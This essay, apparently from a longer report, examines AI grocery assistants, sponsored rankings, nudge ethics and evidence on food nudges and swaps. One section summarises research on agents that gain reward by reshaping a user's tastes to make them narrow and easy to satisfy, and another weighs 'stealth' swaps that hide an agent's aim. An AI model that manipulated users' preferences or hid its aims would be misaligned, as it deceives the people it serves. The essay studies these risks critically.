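In September 2026 Instacart launched an AI shopping assistant called Clementine. According to Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026), it learns from customers' stated preferences and past orders. Customers can set a requirement such as "nut-free" once, and Clementine applies it from then on. They can also ask for "my usuals" and get a list drawn from their order history. Instacart's head of product promises, "Whatever you're craving or planning for, Clementine can get you there." But for the woman with high blood pressure, the food she craves conflicts with what she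 is planning for.

Instacart said in an earlier statement, *Building for Value*, that it wasn't launching ads in its AI assistant yet, "by design", because it wanted to see how people used it first. In December 2026 it was testing ads in the assistant, Clementine, for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026). Albertsons and Kroger, two large American supermarket chains, had already added ads to their AI shopping tools. PYMNTS's *Albertsons Adds Sponsored Product Discovery to AI Grocery Search* (2026) reported Albertsons's change in June, and MediaPost's *Kroger Adds 'Product Listing Ads' In AI Shopping Assistant Results* (2026) reported Kroger's in August.

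Instacart's own data suggest that ads can lead people to food they weren't looking for. PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026) reports that 78% of views of ads inside recipes, one of Instacart's older formats, came outside the product's own aisle, and that 43% of the resulting sales were to customers new to the brand. The figures don't show whether the new food was better or worse for people than what they would have bought otherwise. Companies that sell staples such as lentils can buy ads too, but those with big advertising budgets mostly sell packaged food.

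An agent can also favour a brand without showing an ad. Walmart's assistant, Sparky, turns a photo of a handwritten shopping list into a full basket and picks the brand wherever the list doesn't name one, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*. Tinned soups differ in salt, so if the list just says "soup", the agent's choice affects how much salt the shopper eats. It could choose a soup that serves her January goal, or the brand that pays best. An online shop that offers her a healthier swap at least lets her choose.

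A "sponsored" label helps when an ad has its own space, but much less when a payment moves a dish from third place to first in an ordinary list. The cleanest arrangement is to keep v at zero in the ranking and sell labeled ad spaces beside it.

Sellers may influence even a home agent that has no ads of its own. Instacart has arranged for people to start planning their groceries in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini and finish the order on Instacart. If the first assistant has no stake in the sale but takes the top result from a shop's search, the shop's v still affects the choice.

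Steering for health and steering for profit can both move a user away from what she would otherwise pick, but she may have asked to be steered for health. If she has set w to 0.4 because she wants to eat less salt, the agent is following her reflective goal. Few people would ask for groceries ranked by someone else's profit, though some might accept it in return for free delivery.

Ignoring health isn't always more profitable, however. Khambatta and colleagues' news experiment suggested that serving people's ideals can keep their goodwill, so a grocer may have a reason to set w above zero, especially if it cares more about keeping customers for ten years than about this quarter's sales.

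### Voice orders and bigger baskets

There is still little direct evidence on how these systems change what people choose. Penn State's *Fries with that?* describes an online experiment in which 117 people watched a one-minute video of either a human employee or a voice AI taking an order at a drive-through. They then chose between a cheeseburger with fries and a grilled steak salad with a fruit cup. Those who saw the voice AI were more likely to choose the burger.

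A second study, with 123 people, tested whether mental tiredness was the reason. The researchers think that talking to a machine tires people because they pay closer attention to make sure it has understood them, and that tired people choose what feels good now. In a third study, with 164 people, those who saw a human-like avatar along with the voice made fewer indulgent choices.

The university's account doesn't give the size of any of these effects. The participants were watching a video, weren't going to get a meal and chose between only two options. If tiredness is the cause, a home agent that already knows the usual order might have no such effect, because using it takes so little attention. But nobody set the AI up to sell burgers, and people's choices still shifted. A designer who wants an agent to be neutral therefore needs to check what people order through it.

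In *Customer responses to smart shopping carts in supermarkets*, Gottschalk, Lorenz-Kornfeld and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,418 trips around a German supermarket where every trolley had a screen that could show recommendations, directions and the customer's own shopping list. On average, customers who used the screen spent 32% more, bought 25% more items and stayed 23% longer, according to a university press release by Armstrong.

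Customers chose whether to use the screen, so people planning a big shop may have been more likely to use it. Salvador (2026), in *Shoppers who used smart trolley screens spent 32% more, study finds*, adds that the data came from one shop in one month, and that two of the researchers worked for the company that supplied it. They reported no financial interest in the results. The study measured spending, number of items and shopping time, so it can't show whether the extra food was fruit or biscuits.

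Customers who uploaded a list spent more than others but bought fewer items and finished sooner. Those who touched the screen more than 20 times bought more items and stayed longer, but didn't spend more. The researchers suspect that some of these heavy users were playing with the gadget. Ataman (2026), in *As AI carts enter stores, brands face a new battle for visibility*, suggests instead that the most engaged users of such trolleys are looking for better value.

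Armstrong's press release also contains a small example of a conflict of interest. Gottschalk advises shoppers to stay aware of how digital prompts shape what they buy, while her co-author Yusuf Oc advises supermarkets to promote expensive items in the afternoon and at weekends "to cash in on profligate customers".

Grocers report bigger baskets as well. PYMNTS's *Albertsons AI Assistants Drive Immediate 26% Basket Growth Among Early Adopters* (2026) gives the chain's own figure, and Instacart says that orders through Clementine exceed its average basket of $115. These users chose to try the assistants, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one with the trolleys. But the figures do show that the companies judge their assistants by basket size, which gives them little reason to have an assistant mention the crisps a user already has at home.

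### Tastes change with what people eat

People's taste for salt, at least, can change with their diet, but the scoring rule treats a taste of 0.9 as a fixed fact about the user. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt*, Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman (1982) tested young adults for two months on their usual diets and then for five months on a low-sodium diet. The amount of salt they liked best in soup and crackers fell, but it didn't fall in a comparison group that kept eating as before.

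*Increasing dietary salt alters salt taste preference* (1986), by the same researchers, found that tastes can also move the other way. People who added extra salt to their food for several weeks came to prefer saltier food, but people who swallowed extra salt in tablets didn't. The taste of salty food seems to change the preference more than the salt in the body does. Both studies were small.

The evidence for sugar is less encouraging. In *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity but not perceived pleasantness* (2016), Wise, Nattress and colleagues had people replace 40% of their calories from simple sugars with other food for three months. By the end, they found vanilla puddings about 40% sweeter than a comparison group did, but the level of sweetness they enjoyed hadn't changed. The Sweet Tooth trial, which researchers at Wageningen University reported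 in 2025, put 180 adults on diets with few, some or many sweet foods for six months, and their liking for sweetness didn't change either. An agent can tell someone that she'll probably get used to less salt, but it shouldn't promise that eating less sugar will make her like sweetness less.

An agent that repeats past choices therefore helps form the tastes it is learning. When the woman asks for her usuals, the agent orders salty soup, and eating it keeps her used to salt. The agent then adds her next order to its history as new evidence that she likes salty soup.

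Such an agent will also overestimate how much enjoyment she would lose by changing what she eats. Suppose she rates ordinary soup at 0.8 and low-salt soup at 0.6. After three months of low-salt soup, she would rate it at 0.8 and ordinary soup, which now tastes too salty, at 0.6. An agent that assumes her tastes are fixed expects her to lose 0.2 in every quarter of the year, but she would lose it only in the first. That first quarter still matters, because she would find the soup dull for three months, and many people would give up before their tastes had adapted.

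### When the agent can change what it is supposed to satisfy

If an agent can change what someone likes, "give her what she likes" is no longer a clear instruction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most methods for making AI do what people want assume that each person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every outcome by that person's standards. Carroll and colleagues let the function change. At each moment, the world is in a state s and the person is in a state θ, which determines her current reward function. The agent's actions can alter both states. In a kitchen, s might be what is in the cupboard, and θ how salty she likes her soup.

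If the designers ignore this and train an agent to earn as much reward as it can over a year, changing the person becomes one way to score well, even if no designer intended it. An agent that earns reward for each accepted suggestion could do better if the person's tastes became narrow and predictable, because such tastes are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues find that the incentive is weaker if the agent plans only a short way ahead, but even an agent that considers only tonight's dinner can change someone's tastes by accident. Nutri-ATLAS, which reorders foods by past acceptance and doesn't plan over months, could also change tastes by accident.

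Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an agent should aim for when tastes can change. The soup example shows how three of them can disagree:

- By the tastes she has at the start, ordinary soup wins the year by 3.2 to 2.4, adding up the four quarters.
- By the tastes she has at each moment, ordinary soup still wins, but only by 3.2 to 3.0.
- By the tastes she has at the end, the two diets tie at 3.2, because each leaves her liking the soup she has been eating.

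The tie shows a problem with defending steering on the grounds that people will come to like the result. A soup company that got her used to more salt could make the same defense. Her later enjoyment shows that she lost little pleasure in the long run, but it didn't entitle anyone to change her tastes. Her blood pressure and what she said in January are better arguments for the low-salt soup, and the company can't use either to defend a saltier one.

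Another definition uses the tastes she would have developed without the agent. Those tastes would still have been shaped by things like supermarkets putting crisps next to the till, so it's hard to see why they should have special authority. The most cautious definition lets the agent act only if the result is better than doing nothing by the standards of every reward function she has along the way. A single evening when she cares only about flavour could be enough to rule out the low-salt soup. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either allow influence that people wouldn't want or make the agent too cautious to be much use.

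A household agent can avoid part of the problem by asking before it changes anything. It could tell the user that most people get used to less salt within a few months and offer to order low-salt soup for twelve weeks. If she agrees, she has chosen the change in her tastes as well as the soup. The agent should leave her low ratings from the first few weeks out of its long-term record, since they describe tastes she is trying to change. After the twelve weeks, it can serve her small bowls of the low-salt and ordinary soups without saying which is which. If she still prefers the ordinary soup, the agent puts it back on the shopping list.

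## Cafeteria placement and defaults

A home agent has to put something at the top of a list, though it can ask before putting low-salt soup there. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein based the best-known defence of steering people's choices on the fact that canteens, too, must put some food first. In *Nudge* (2008), they imagine Carolyn, who runs the food service for a large city's schools. She finds that rearranging the food, without changing the menu, can raise or lower the amount children take of many items by as much as 25%.

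Carolyn's friends suggest five ways to use this power. She could arrange the food to leave the children best off, choose the order at random, try to get the children to pick what they would have picked on their own, maximise profits, or favour the suppliers that offer her the biggest bribes. Thaler and Sunstein think she should obviously turn down the bribes, and that a school shouldn't make money by making its pupils less healthy. A random order would put cake first in some schools and harm the children there for no reason. And if the children's picks depend on where the food is, they have no independent choices for her to copy. So Carolyn should arrange the food to leave the children best off.

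Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", in a passage that *Applying Nudge to Public Health Policy* (Murayama, Takagi and colleagues, 2023) quotes. They call their position libertarian paternalism because it leaves every option open while aiming at the person's own good.

The food has to go somewhere, but nobody has to place it for its effect on what people eat. A manager who puts the soup next to the only socket because it needs power affects lunch without steering anyone. Carolyn can't plead ignorance, since she knows how each layout changes what the children eat. She could still choose the layout with the shortest queue and accept whatever they then eat.

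Defaults are easier to avoid than shelf positions. A default is what a person gets by doing nothing, so even getting no lunch is a default. But a caterer can often ask guests to choose instead of assigning them a meal, for example with a booking form that they can't submit until they have picked one.

### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard bars Carolyn from imposing her own tastes. If a man thinks about it calmly and still prefers cake every day, nudging him toward an apple fails the standard, even if he loses weight.

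The standard leaves open which judgement counts when a person has made two, like the woman who asked for less salt in January and crisps in March. The economist Robert Sugden sees a more basic problem. In 2016, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that behavioural economists picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On that view, a planner should be able to find the person's true preference by correcting for inattention, ignorance and weak will.

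Suppose a customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front. Even with full information, plenty of time and perfect concentration, he may still feel more like eating whatever he has just seen, and that isn't a mistake in reasoning. If so, he has no true preference between cake and fruit for Carolyn to serve.

Sunstein replied in 2018 that many cases are easier than this. Some people already know what they want and only need help finding it, like a driver using a GPS. Others know they have a problem with self-control and would welcome help. He conceded that when a nudge shapes what people want, they may be content with either result, so the standard doesn't determine which is better.

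Sugden doubts that people who say they should eat better are asking anyone to steer them. In Sadoff and colleagues' grocery experiment, only about half of the shoppers chose to bind themselves to their advance orders, which gives some support to both his view and the opposing one.

Unlike a canteen, a home agent could find out whether its user fits Sugden's description. With her permission, it could list crisps first on some evenings and nuts first on others. If she picks crisps wherever they appear, she has a real preference for them, at least in the evening. If she picks whatever is listed first, her choice depends on the order, and her January goal is a good reason to list nuts first.

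### Does a nudge bypass deliberation?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accepted in 2010 that nudges leave people's options alone, but they worried about people's control over their own choices. A calorie count gives someone a reason, which she can weigh or ignore. Fruit at the front of the line works because people grab what they see first, whether or not they have a reason to. Hausman and Welch thought this kind of influence could in one way threaten liberty more than open coercion, because people can see a ban and argue against it. They also thought it matters whether someone shapes a choice on purpose, even if chance would have shaped it anyway.

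Defenders of nudging can answer that hardly anyone deliberates in a lunch queue. If the cake were in front instead of the fruit, customers would take the cake for that reason. The nudge replaces an accidental placement with a deliberate one, and anyone who stops to think can still take the cake. This argument works well for a lunch queue, but less well for someone who has been weighing up the options and then finds that the one she was leaning towards has moved to the second page.

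The evidence on how nudges work is mixed. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, reports that nudges affect people about equally whether they decide automatically or deliberately. The effect does depend on whether a person already wanted the option that the nudge favours. If that's right, nudges mostly help people do things they had some wish to do.

But in INSEAD Knowledge's *Which Healthy Eating Nudges Work Best?*, the marketing researcher Pierre Chandon writes that the strongest food nudges work because they don't depend on "people's collaboration or volition". Hausman and Welch were worried about this. Someone who eats less because her plate is smaller hasn't deliberated about how much to eat, though she may be glad of the result later.

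### Does telling people spoil the nudge?

The philosopher Luc Bovens observed in 2009 that nudges tend to work best when people are unaware of them. If Carolyn tells the pupils that she moved the fruit to improve their diets, some may walk past it on principle. Thaler and Sunstein had asked only that planners be willing to defend their nudges in public. Bovens thought that an alert person should be able to spot each nudge as it happened, and that a general announcement wasn't enough.

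In 2016, Kroese and colleagues tested whether disclosing a nudge weakens it, using three snack shops in a railway station. Tørris and Mobekk (2019) describe the trial in *Improving Cardiovascular Health through Nudging Healthier Food Choices*. One shop moved its healthy products to a better position, another did the same and put up a sign explaining why, and a third changed nothing. Both shops that moved the products sold more healthy food than the third, so the sign didn't cancel the effect. However, the trial included only three shops, and travellers may not have read the sign. Neither of the shops that moved products sold less unhealthy food, so some people may have bought an extra snack.

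Defaults also seem to still work when people are told about them. In a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in forms about their end-of-life care with one option already selected. The default still swayed many of the people the researchers had told about it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* likewise concludes that disclosure doesn't change how susceptible people are. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pools the studies that compare open and hidden nudges and calls for more diverse research.

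So the practical excuse for hiding a nudge is weak. But people who go along with a disclosed nudge haven't necessarily agreed to it, since some may not know how to correct for its influence. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found in 2016 that disclosing a default did little to reduce its effect, but that asking people to spell out their own preferences did reduce it. A home agent should count that reduction as a success, because a low-salt default that stops working once the user says what she wants wasn't carrying out her wishes.

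### Which food nudges people accept

Most people say they don't mind food nudges. *Are You "Nudgeable"?* (Kawa, Gijselaers and colleagues, 2022) cites a representative British survey in which 57% to 71% of people accepted healthy-eating nudges, depending on the type. In a German survey, 71% accepted specific nudges.

Kawa and colleagues also asked 1,032 students at a German university about nine cafeteria nudges. The students fell into three groups with different levels of acceptance, but every group at least moderately accepted defaults and changes that made healthy food more noticeable. Students who thought the university or cafeteria was responsible for promoting healthy eating were more accepting. Only about one in nine invited students took part, and the invitation was to a health survey, so the sample may have leaned towards students who favour such nudges.

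Chandon reports that the more effective a nudge is, the less people approve of it. Kawa and colleagues cite research that seems to show the opposite, that greater acceptance goes with greater effectiveness. Both could be true. People who accept a particular nudge may respond to it more than people who resent it, while the public as a whole still prefers weak nudges, such as labels, to strong ones, such as smaller portions.

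A majority's approval may be enough to justify a canteen's layout, because the canteen has to choose one for everyone. It isn't enough for a household agent. Even if seven in ten people would accept having crisps at the bottom of the list, this user may not be one of them, and the agent can ask her.

### How much do food nudges change?

*The efficacy of nudge theory strategies in influencing adult dietary behaviour* (Arno and Thomas, 2016) combined 42 results from 37 papers and found that nudges increased healthier choices by 15.3% on average. That average mixes very different outcomes, such as vegetable purchases and calories eaten. Almost half the studies took place in laboratories, and the most common sample size was under 100.

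The individual results vary widely. Four restaurant and canteen studies with samples of more than 7,000 found improvements of 2.2% or less, and in one of them choices got slightly worse. Laboratory experiments with 59 and 67 people found changes of 45% and 41%. Small studies may exaggerate effects, but pack and bowl size may also matter more than labels, since the four large studies all tested calorie or nutrition labels while the two small ones changed the size of snack packs and serving bowls. The review also includes work by Brian Wansink, a Cornell food researcher who resigned after the university found he had committed academic misconduct. Journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

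Cadario and Chandon (2020), in *Which healthy eating nudges work best?*, left out laboratory studies and analysed 299 results from field experiments. They reported effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals. The overall d was 0.23, a small effect. Nudges that informed people had a d of 0.12, those that appealed to feelings 0.24, and those that changed how easy it was to take or eat something 0.39. Chandon's summary in INSEAD Knowledge converts the effect of each type of nudge into calories:

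| Nudge | Example | Estimated cut in kcal a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plain nutrition facts | Calorie counts | 54 |
| Visibility | A healthy dish on the menu's first page | 70 |
| Labels that interpret the facts | Traffic-light colours | 91 |
| Encouragement | A server offers a half-portion of fries | 129 |
| Appeals to pleasure | A tempting name for carrots | 172 |
| Convenience | Fruit that is already cut up | 199 |
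| Size | Smaller plates or portions | 320 |

Chandon estimated these daily reductions in calories, rather than measuring them, by multiplying each d by 537 kcal, the spread in adults' daily intake. This treats the nudge as though it affected everything a person eats, but someone who takes fewer fries at lunch may eat more at dinner.

The table suggests that the agent would probably have more effect by keeping the woman's crisps on the top shelf, which makes them harder to get, than by listing them last, which changes what she sees. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, found a similar pattern across 184 papers on randomised field trials, not all of them about food. Changing the effort an action takes worked better than trying to change people's inner motivation, though they warned that publication bias might have affected the results.

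Trials in real canteens have often been disappointing. Tørris and Mobekk describe a seven-month experiment by Cohen and colleagues in 14 American schools. Some schools put vegetables at the start of the lunch line, fruit in attractive containers and plain milk in front of chocolate milk. Pupils' odds of taking fruit rose by 45% and of taking vegetables by 91%, but the new layout on its own had no detectable effect on what they ate. In other schools a chef improved the recipes, which raised the odds of taking fruit more than the new layout did, roughly tripling them.

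In another trial, of ten middle schools, pupils took 36% more fruit and ate 23% more in the schools that made it more visible, convenient and attractive. In six workplace canteens, cutting portion sizes by at least 10% produced no significant overall change in the calories people bought, although size ranks first in Chandon's table.

Defaults may be stronger. Schäufele-Elbers, Bosnjak and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging meat off the plate in foodservice?*, pooled 33 field experiments on meat, many of which must have been run for the climate as much as for health. Making a meatless dish the default cut meat consumption by 54% on average, while giving people information had no effect. About 30% of all the interventions increased meat consumption. The researchers estimate that a nudge in a new canteen could do anything from halving meat consumption to raising it by 28%.

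The evidence on placement is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions* (2025) found ten reviews covering 41 changes to the position of food or menu items, but gave only one of the ten a high confidence rating.

### Publication bias

Suppose eight canteens move fruit to eye level, and it has no effect on sales. Fruit sales still vary by chance, changing by −12%, −9%, −5%, −1%, +1%, +5%, +9% and +12%, which averages to zero. If only the two canteens with the biggest increases publish their results, the published average will be an increase of 10.5%. This is publication bias, and adding more published studies doesn't correct it.

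Statisticians can look for signs of unpublished studies by comparing small studies with large ones. Chance affects the results of small studies more, so if journals mostly publish striking results, the small studies in print will show bigger effects than the large ones. Small studies can also find bigger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as researchers taking more care over each participant, so any correction involves some guesswork.

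In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data and reported 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original conclusion and reported a corrected average just below zero.

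The result for food was less clear. Before correction, food had the largest effect of any domain, at 0.66. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced it to 0.02 when they used every estimate, but only to 0.27 when they used the most precise estimate from each study. The second figure had a range of 0 to 0.64, so it's compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. They also found that effects varied widely, and they accept that some nudges may work even if the average is close to zero.

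Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on the corrections' assumption that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve, with as many below the average as above it. Under that assumption, if the average is about zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the models imply that researchers left most of the backfires unpublished. The published data also fit another possibility, that most nudges do a little good, a few do a lot, and not many backfire.

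Replication Index then looks only at the positive results and estimates their average effect at 0.37 after correction, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but a canteen manager can't tell in advance whether hers will be one of them. If canteens in general are like the ones in the meat experiments, there's a fair chance it won't be.

One study in the data shows how odd these averages can be. Diliberti and colleagues served larger portions in a cafeteria on some days, and customers ate more. The effect size (d) for the main dish was 3.08, which is implausibly large. Many customers cleared their plates and so counted as eating exactly the same amount, and dividing the difference in average intake by that small spread inflated d. For the whole meal, d was about 0.8. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used the same meta-analysis to criticise averaging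 such different studies.

Governments' own trials avoid some of these problems because researchers can get the full record, including the failures. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 126 trials, covering more than 23 million people, from two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, those nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in trials published in academic journals.

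Newer work hasn't settled the size of the effect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges and found an average effect of 0.27, which became 0.29 under one method of correction and 0.004 under another. The figure for food was 0.33.

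Calorie counts probably have very little effect on what people eat. Smaller portions and healthier defaults often change it, though by less than early studies suggested. Weak effects also matter ethically, as the title of *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) suggests. A nudge with little effect barely threatens people's control over what they eat, but it also does too little good to justify hiding it from them.

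### A layout for one person

Carolyn sets out one counter for everyone. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that software can nudge more powerfully, by collecting data on each person and continually rearranging their choices according to how they last responded. She called this "hypernudging". *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* (2026) similarly contrasts fruit that stays at eye level with recommendations that adapt as people use them.

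A home agent might learn over sixty evenings that the woman picks nuts when they come with a photograph, she has had a long day, and the list has only three items. She may know none of this about herself. Pupils in a canteen all see the same counter, so they can discuss it and their parents can complain, but nobody else sees her list. If one arrangement fails, the agent can try another the next night until something works, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a nudge must be easy to avoid.

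The best reply is that personal nudges can also fit people better. Sunstein has argued that a single default for everyone suits some people badly, and that a default chosen for each person could avoid this. Carolyn has to use the same layout for a child who eats too little and a child who eats too much. An agent that knows the woman has high blood pressure and likes sweet food can put low-salt food first and leave her biscuits where they are. Personalisation helps her if the agent uses it to learn which foods she'd be glad to see first, but not if the agent uses it to learn when she is too tired to object.

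Changing the order of a list on a screen does seem to affect what people choose. Starke, Willemsen and Trattner (2021), in *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness*, asked 239 people to search for recipes such as burgers and curries and pick the ones they liked most. People chose healthier recipes when the healthier ones were listed first or had more attractive pictures, and they were no less satisfied with their choices. The study didn't test whether anyone cooked the recipes. *Digital Interventions Targeting Healthy and Sustainable Eating Behavior* (2026) pooled 41 studies of digital tools in general and found an average effect of d = 0.33, but estimated that a new tool's effect could fall anywhere from −0.21 to 0.87.

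Carolyn's argument applies to fewer choices in a home than in a school. If the woman asks for salted crisps by name, the agent can just fetch the bag. If it shows her a list with nuts at the top instead, it can't claim the ordering was unavoidable, because she didn't need a list. But if she asks what there is to eat, the agent has to mention something first. Sorting by her past picks isn't neutral, since the agent helped shape them.

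Carolyn also has to guess what her pupils would judge best for themselves, because she can't interview thousands of children. The agent has only one user and can ask her, at a time when she isn't hungry, whether she'd like low-salt snacks listed first when she asks for ideas. If she says yes, the order carries out her instruction and is no longer paternalistic. If she says no, the agent should use a plain order, such as alphabetical, and stop using the order to try to improve what she eats.

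If she never answers, the agent is roughly in Carolyn's position. It can reasonably put the nuts first, because her remark in January is the best evidence it has of what she wants. It should keep the crisps on the same screen and keep the order fixed instead of testing new ones every night. A line above the list should tell her that low-salt snacks come first because of what she said in January, and a button should let her change the order.

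## Healthier swaps and comments at the moment of ordering

Listing nuts first can influence the woman before she chooses anything. An agent can also wait until she asks for salted crisps, then offer a healthier swap or comment on how salty the crisps are. Researchers have tested swaps mostly in online supermarkets, and comments mostly with chatbots and voice assistants.

### A trial of swaps for health and for the climate

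Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, had 1,201 American adults shop three times, about a week apart, in an online grocery store built for the study. The store looked like a real supermarket's website and sold 5,550 products. Each person had about $50 to spend on drinks, ready meals, dairy, meat and meat substitutes, soups, and sweets and snacks. Everyone shopped without advice on the first visit. For the other two, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a group and recommended health swaps, climate swaps, both or neither.

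In the health group, every product had a nutrition grade of A, B, C, D or F. If a shopper tried to add a product graded C or lower, the store showed her up to eight similar products graded A or B, and she could ask to see more. She could take one of them or keep her original choice. Shoppers accepted 27% of the health swaps offered, 25% of the climate swaps and 27% of the combined ones.

The researchers scored each basket with the Ofcom model, a nutrient score developed in the UK to regulate food advertising to children. Foods score worse for calories, saturated fat, sugar and salt, and better for fibre, protein, fruit, vegetables and nuts. Scores run from 1 to 100, and higher is healthier. The health swaps raised the average score by 4.7 points compared with the group that got no swaps (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.0), the combined swaps by 4.0 points and the climate swaps by 2.4.

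### What 4.7 points means

Suppose a basket of eleven items has an average score of 57.7, as baskets in the trial did before the swaps began. In this example, replacing crisps (which score 52) with unsalted nuts (74) and sausages (40) with turkey burgers (70) adds 52 points in total, or about 4.7 per item, which raises the average to 62.4.

But few people in the trial can have made two such swaps per visit. The store offered shoppers in the health group an average of 2.3 swaps per visit, and they accepted 27% of them, or about 0.6 per basket. To produce the whole effect, each accepted swap would have had to improve a product's score by about 85 points, most of the scale. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the grades, which shoppers saw before they picked anything. Grummon and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects, because everyone who got swaps also got grades.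 A home agent that offers swaps by voice, with no grades on the food, would probably have a smaller effect.

It may also do little for someone who wants less salt. The health swaps reduced saturated fat and sugar and increased fibre, but had no statistically significant effect on sodium. A score that combines many nutrients can improve while salt stays the same, so an agent helping this woman should choose swaps by their salt content.

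Grummon and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and linked each 2-point improvement in diet on the Ofcom score to a 14% lower risk of cardiovascular disease. The study was about people's usual diets, and people with better diets may also be healthier for other reasons, so it doesn't show that one healthier basket lowers anyone's risk.

Nobody in this trial ate the food. To encourage shoppers to choose things they wanted, the researchers told them that 25 of them would receive the groceries they had picked, but later gave the winners $50 instead. Almost all participants (94%) said they would pick similar products in real life, but simulated shopping can't show whether someone would finish the turkey burgers, buy crisps on the way home, or still accept swaps six months later.

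### Swaps for a goal the user doesn't have

The store chose climate swaps only by carbon footprint, the greenhouse gases released in producing a food. These swaps cut the average footprint of people's groceries by about 39%. They also made the baskets somewhat healthier, because the store's lower-carbon products tended to be healthier. Grummon and colleagues suggest that climate swaps could be a "stealth" way to improve the diets of people who don't respond to health messages.

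An agent that did this would be hiding its aim. Suppose the woman ignores every remark about salt, so the agent starts telling her that bean chilli is better for the planet. That may be true, but she can't object to being steered for her health if she thinks the suggestion is about the climate. The trial's climate swaps were honest because the store chose them for the climate and labelled them that way.

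It is less clear whether an agent may openly suggest swaps that are better for the climate to a user who has never mentioned the climate. Such suggestions aren't paternalistic, since they are meant to benefit other people. A friend might make one over dinner, but the company behind an agent could make the same one in a million kitchens at once. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask once whether the user would like these swaps, say that the idea came from the company, and drop it if the user says no.

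The agent shouldn't assume that she shares the goal behind a swap just because she accepts it. The health swaps worked about as well for people who cared little about their health as for people who cared a lot, and the same was true of climate swaps and concern for the environment. Grummon and colleagues take this as a sign that swaps may work equally well for many kinds of people. But if swaps mainly helped people act on goals they already had, they should have worked best for people with those goals. Perhaps those people already shopped that way and had less to improve, or perhaps many shoppers just took what the store suggested.

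Health and climate goals can also conflict. Low-fat dairy is fairly healthy but can have a large carbon footprint, while some meat substitutes have a small footprint but aren't very healthy. In the combined group, the store offered only swaps that improved one score without worsening the other. Similarly, an agent that offers this woman climate swaps should offer only those that don't add salt.

### How often people accept swaps

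People accepted fewer swaps in earlier simulated supermarkets. In *A randomised experiment of health, cost and social norm message frames*, they accepted 12.9%. It made no significant difference whether the store said the alternative had fewer calories, cost less or was more popular. In *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions*, the typical shopper accepted 14% of swaps when the store only offered swaps, but none when it also displayed healthier products prominently. Shoppers willing to buy something healthier may already have picked it from the display.

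Forwood, Ahern and colleagues (2015), in *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases*, studied 720 British shoppers, most of whom were offered swaps to food with fewer calories per gram. Those shoppers got about four offers each, and 47% of them accepted none. They accepted 36% of the swaps for pasta, rice and noodles, but only 19% of those for crisps, snacks and nuts. They were also more likely to refuse when the alternative had far fewer calories. So the woman's crisps are a hard case, and the agent may have more success if it suggests slightly less salty crisps instead of carrot sticks.

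Shoppers were more likely to accept a swap when the store offered it as they picked a product than when it saved all the offers for the checkout. Forwood and colleagues had also expected people to accept more swaps if they had agreed to receive them, but found no difference. However, the study varied consent only through the wording of an introductory message. One group read "Please shop using the website", and the other read "Your task is to shop using the website". The result is therefore weak evidence about someone who has asked her own agent for help with salt.

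Fewer trials have used real groceries. Huang, Barzi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects on Saturated Fat Purchases of Providing Internet Shoppers*, ran one with 497 customers of an online supermarket in Sydney. Just before checkout, half of them saw lower-fat alternatives to the products they had picked, and the other half read general advice about fat. The offers cut saturated fat by about 10% in the foods studied. The effect shrank as customers shopped again, possibly because they had learned to pick lower-fat products before the offers appeared, and perhaps also because they had tired of the offers, which they could skip after the first time.

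Wu, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an online food shopping intervention to reduce salt purchases*, studied 185 Australians with high blood pressure. Half used SaltSwitch, a browser extension that suggests similar, less salty products when someone selects an item in a real online supermarket. Over 12 weeks, the packaged food they bought had 204 mg less sodium per 1,000 kilocalories than the other group's (95% confidence interval 56 to 352), a reduction of about a sixth. Although 86% of the SaltSwitch users made at least one switch, they did so in only 35% of their shopping sessions.

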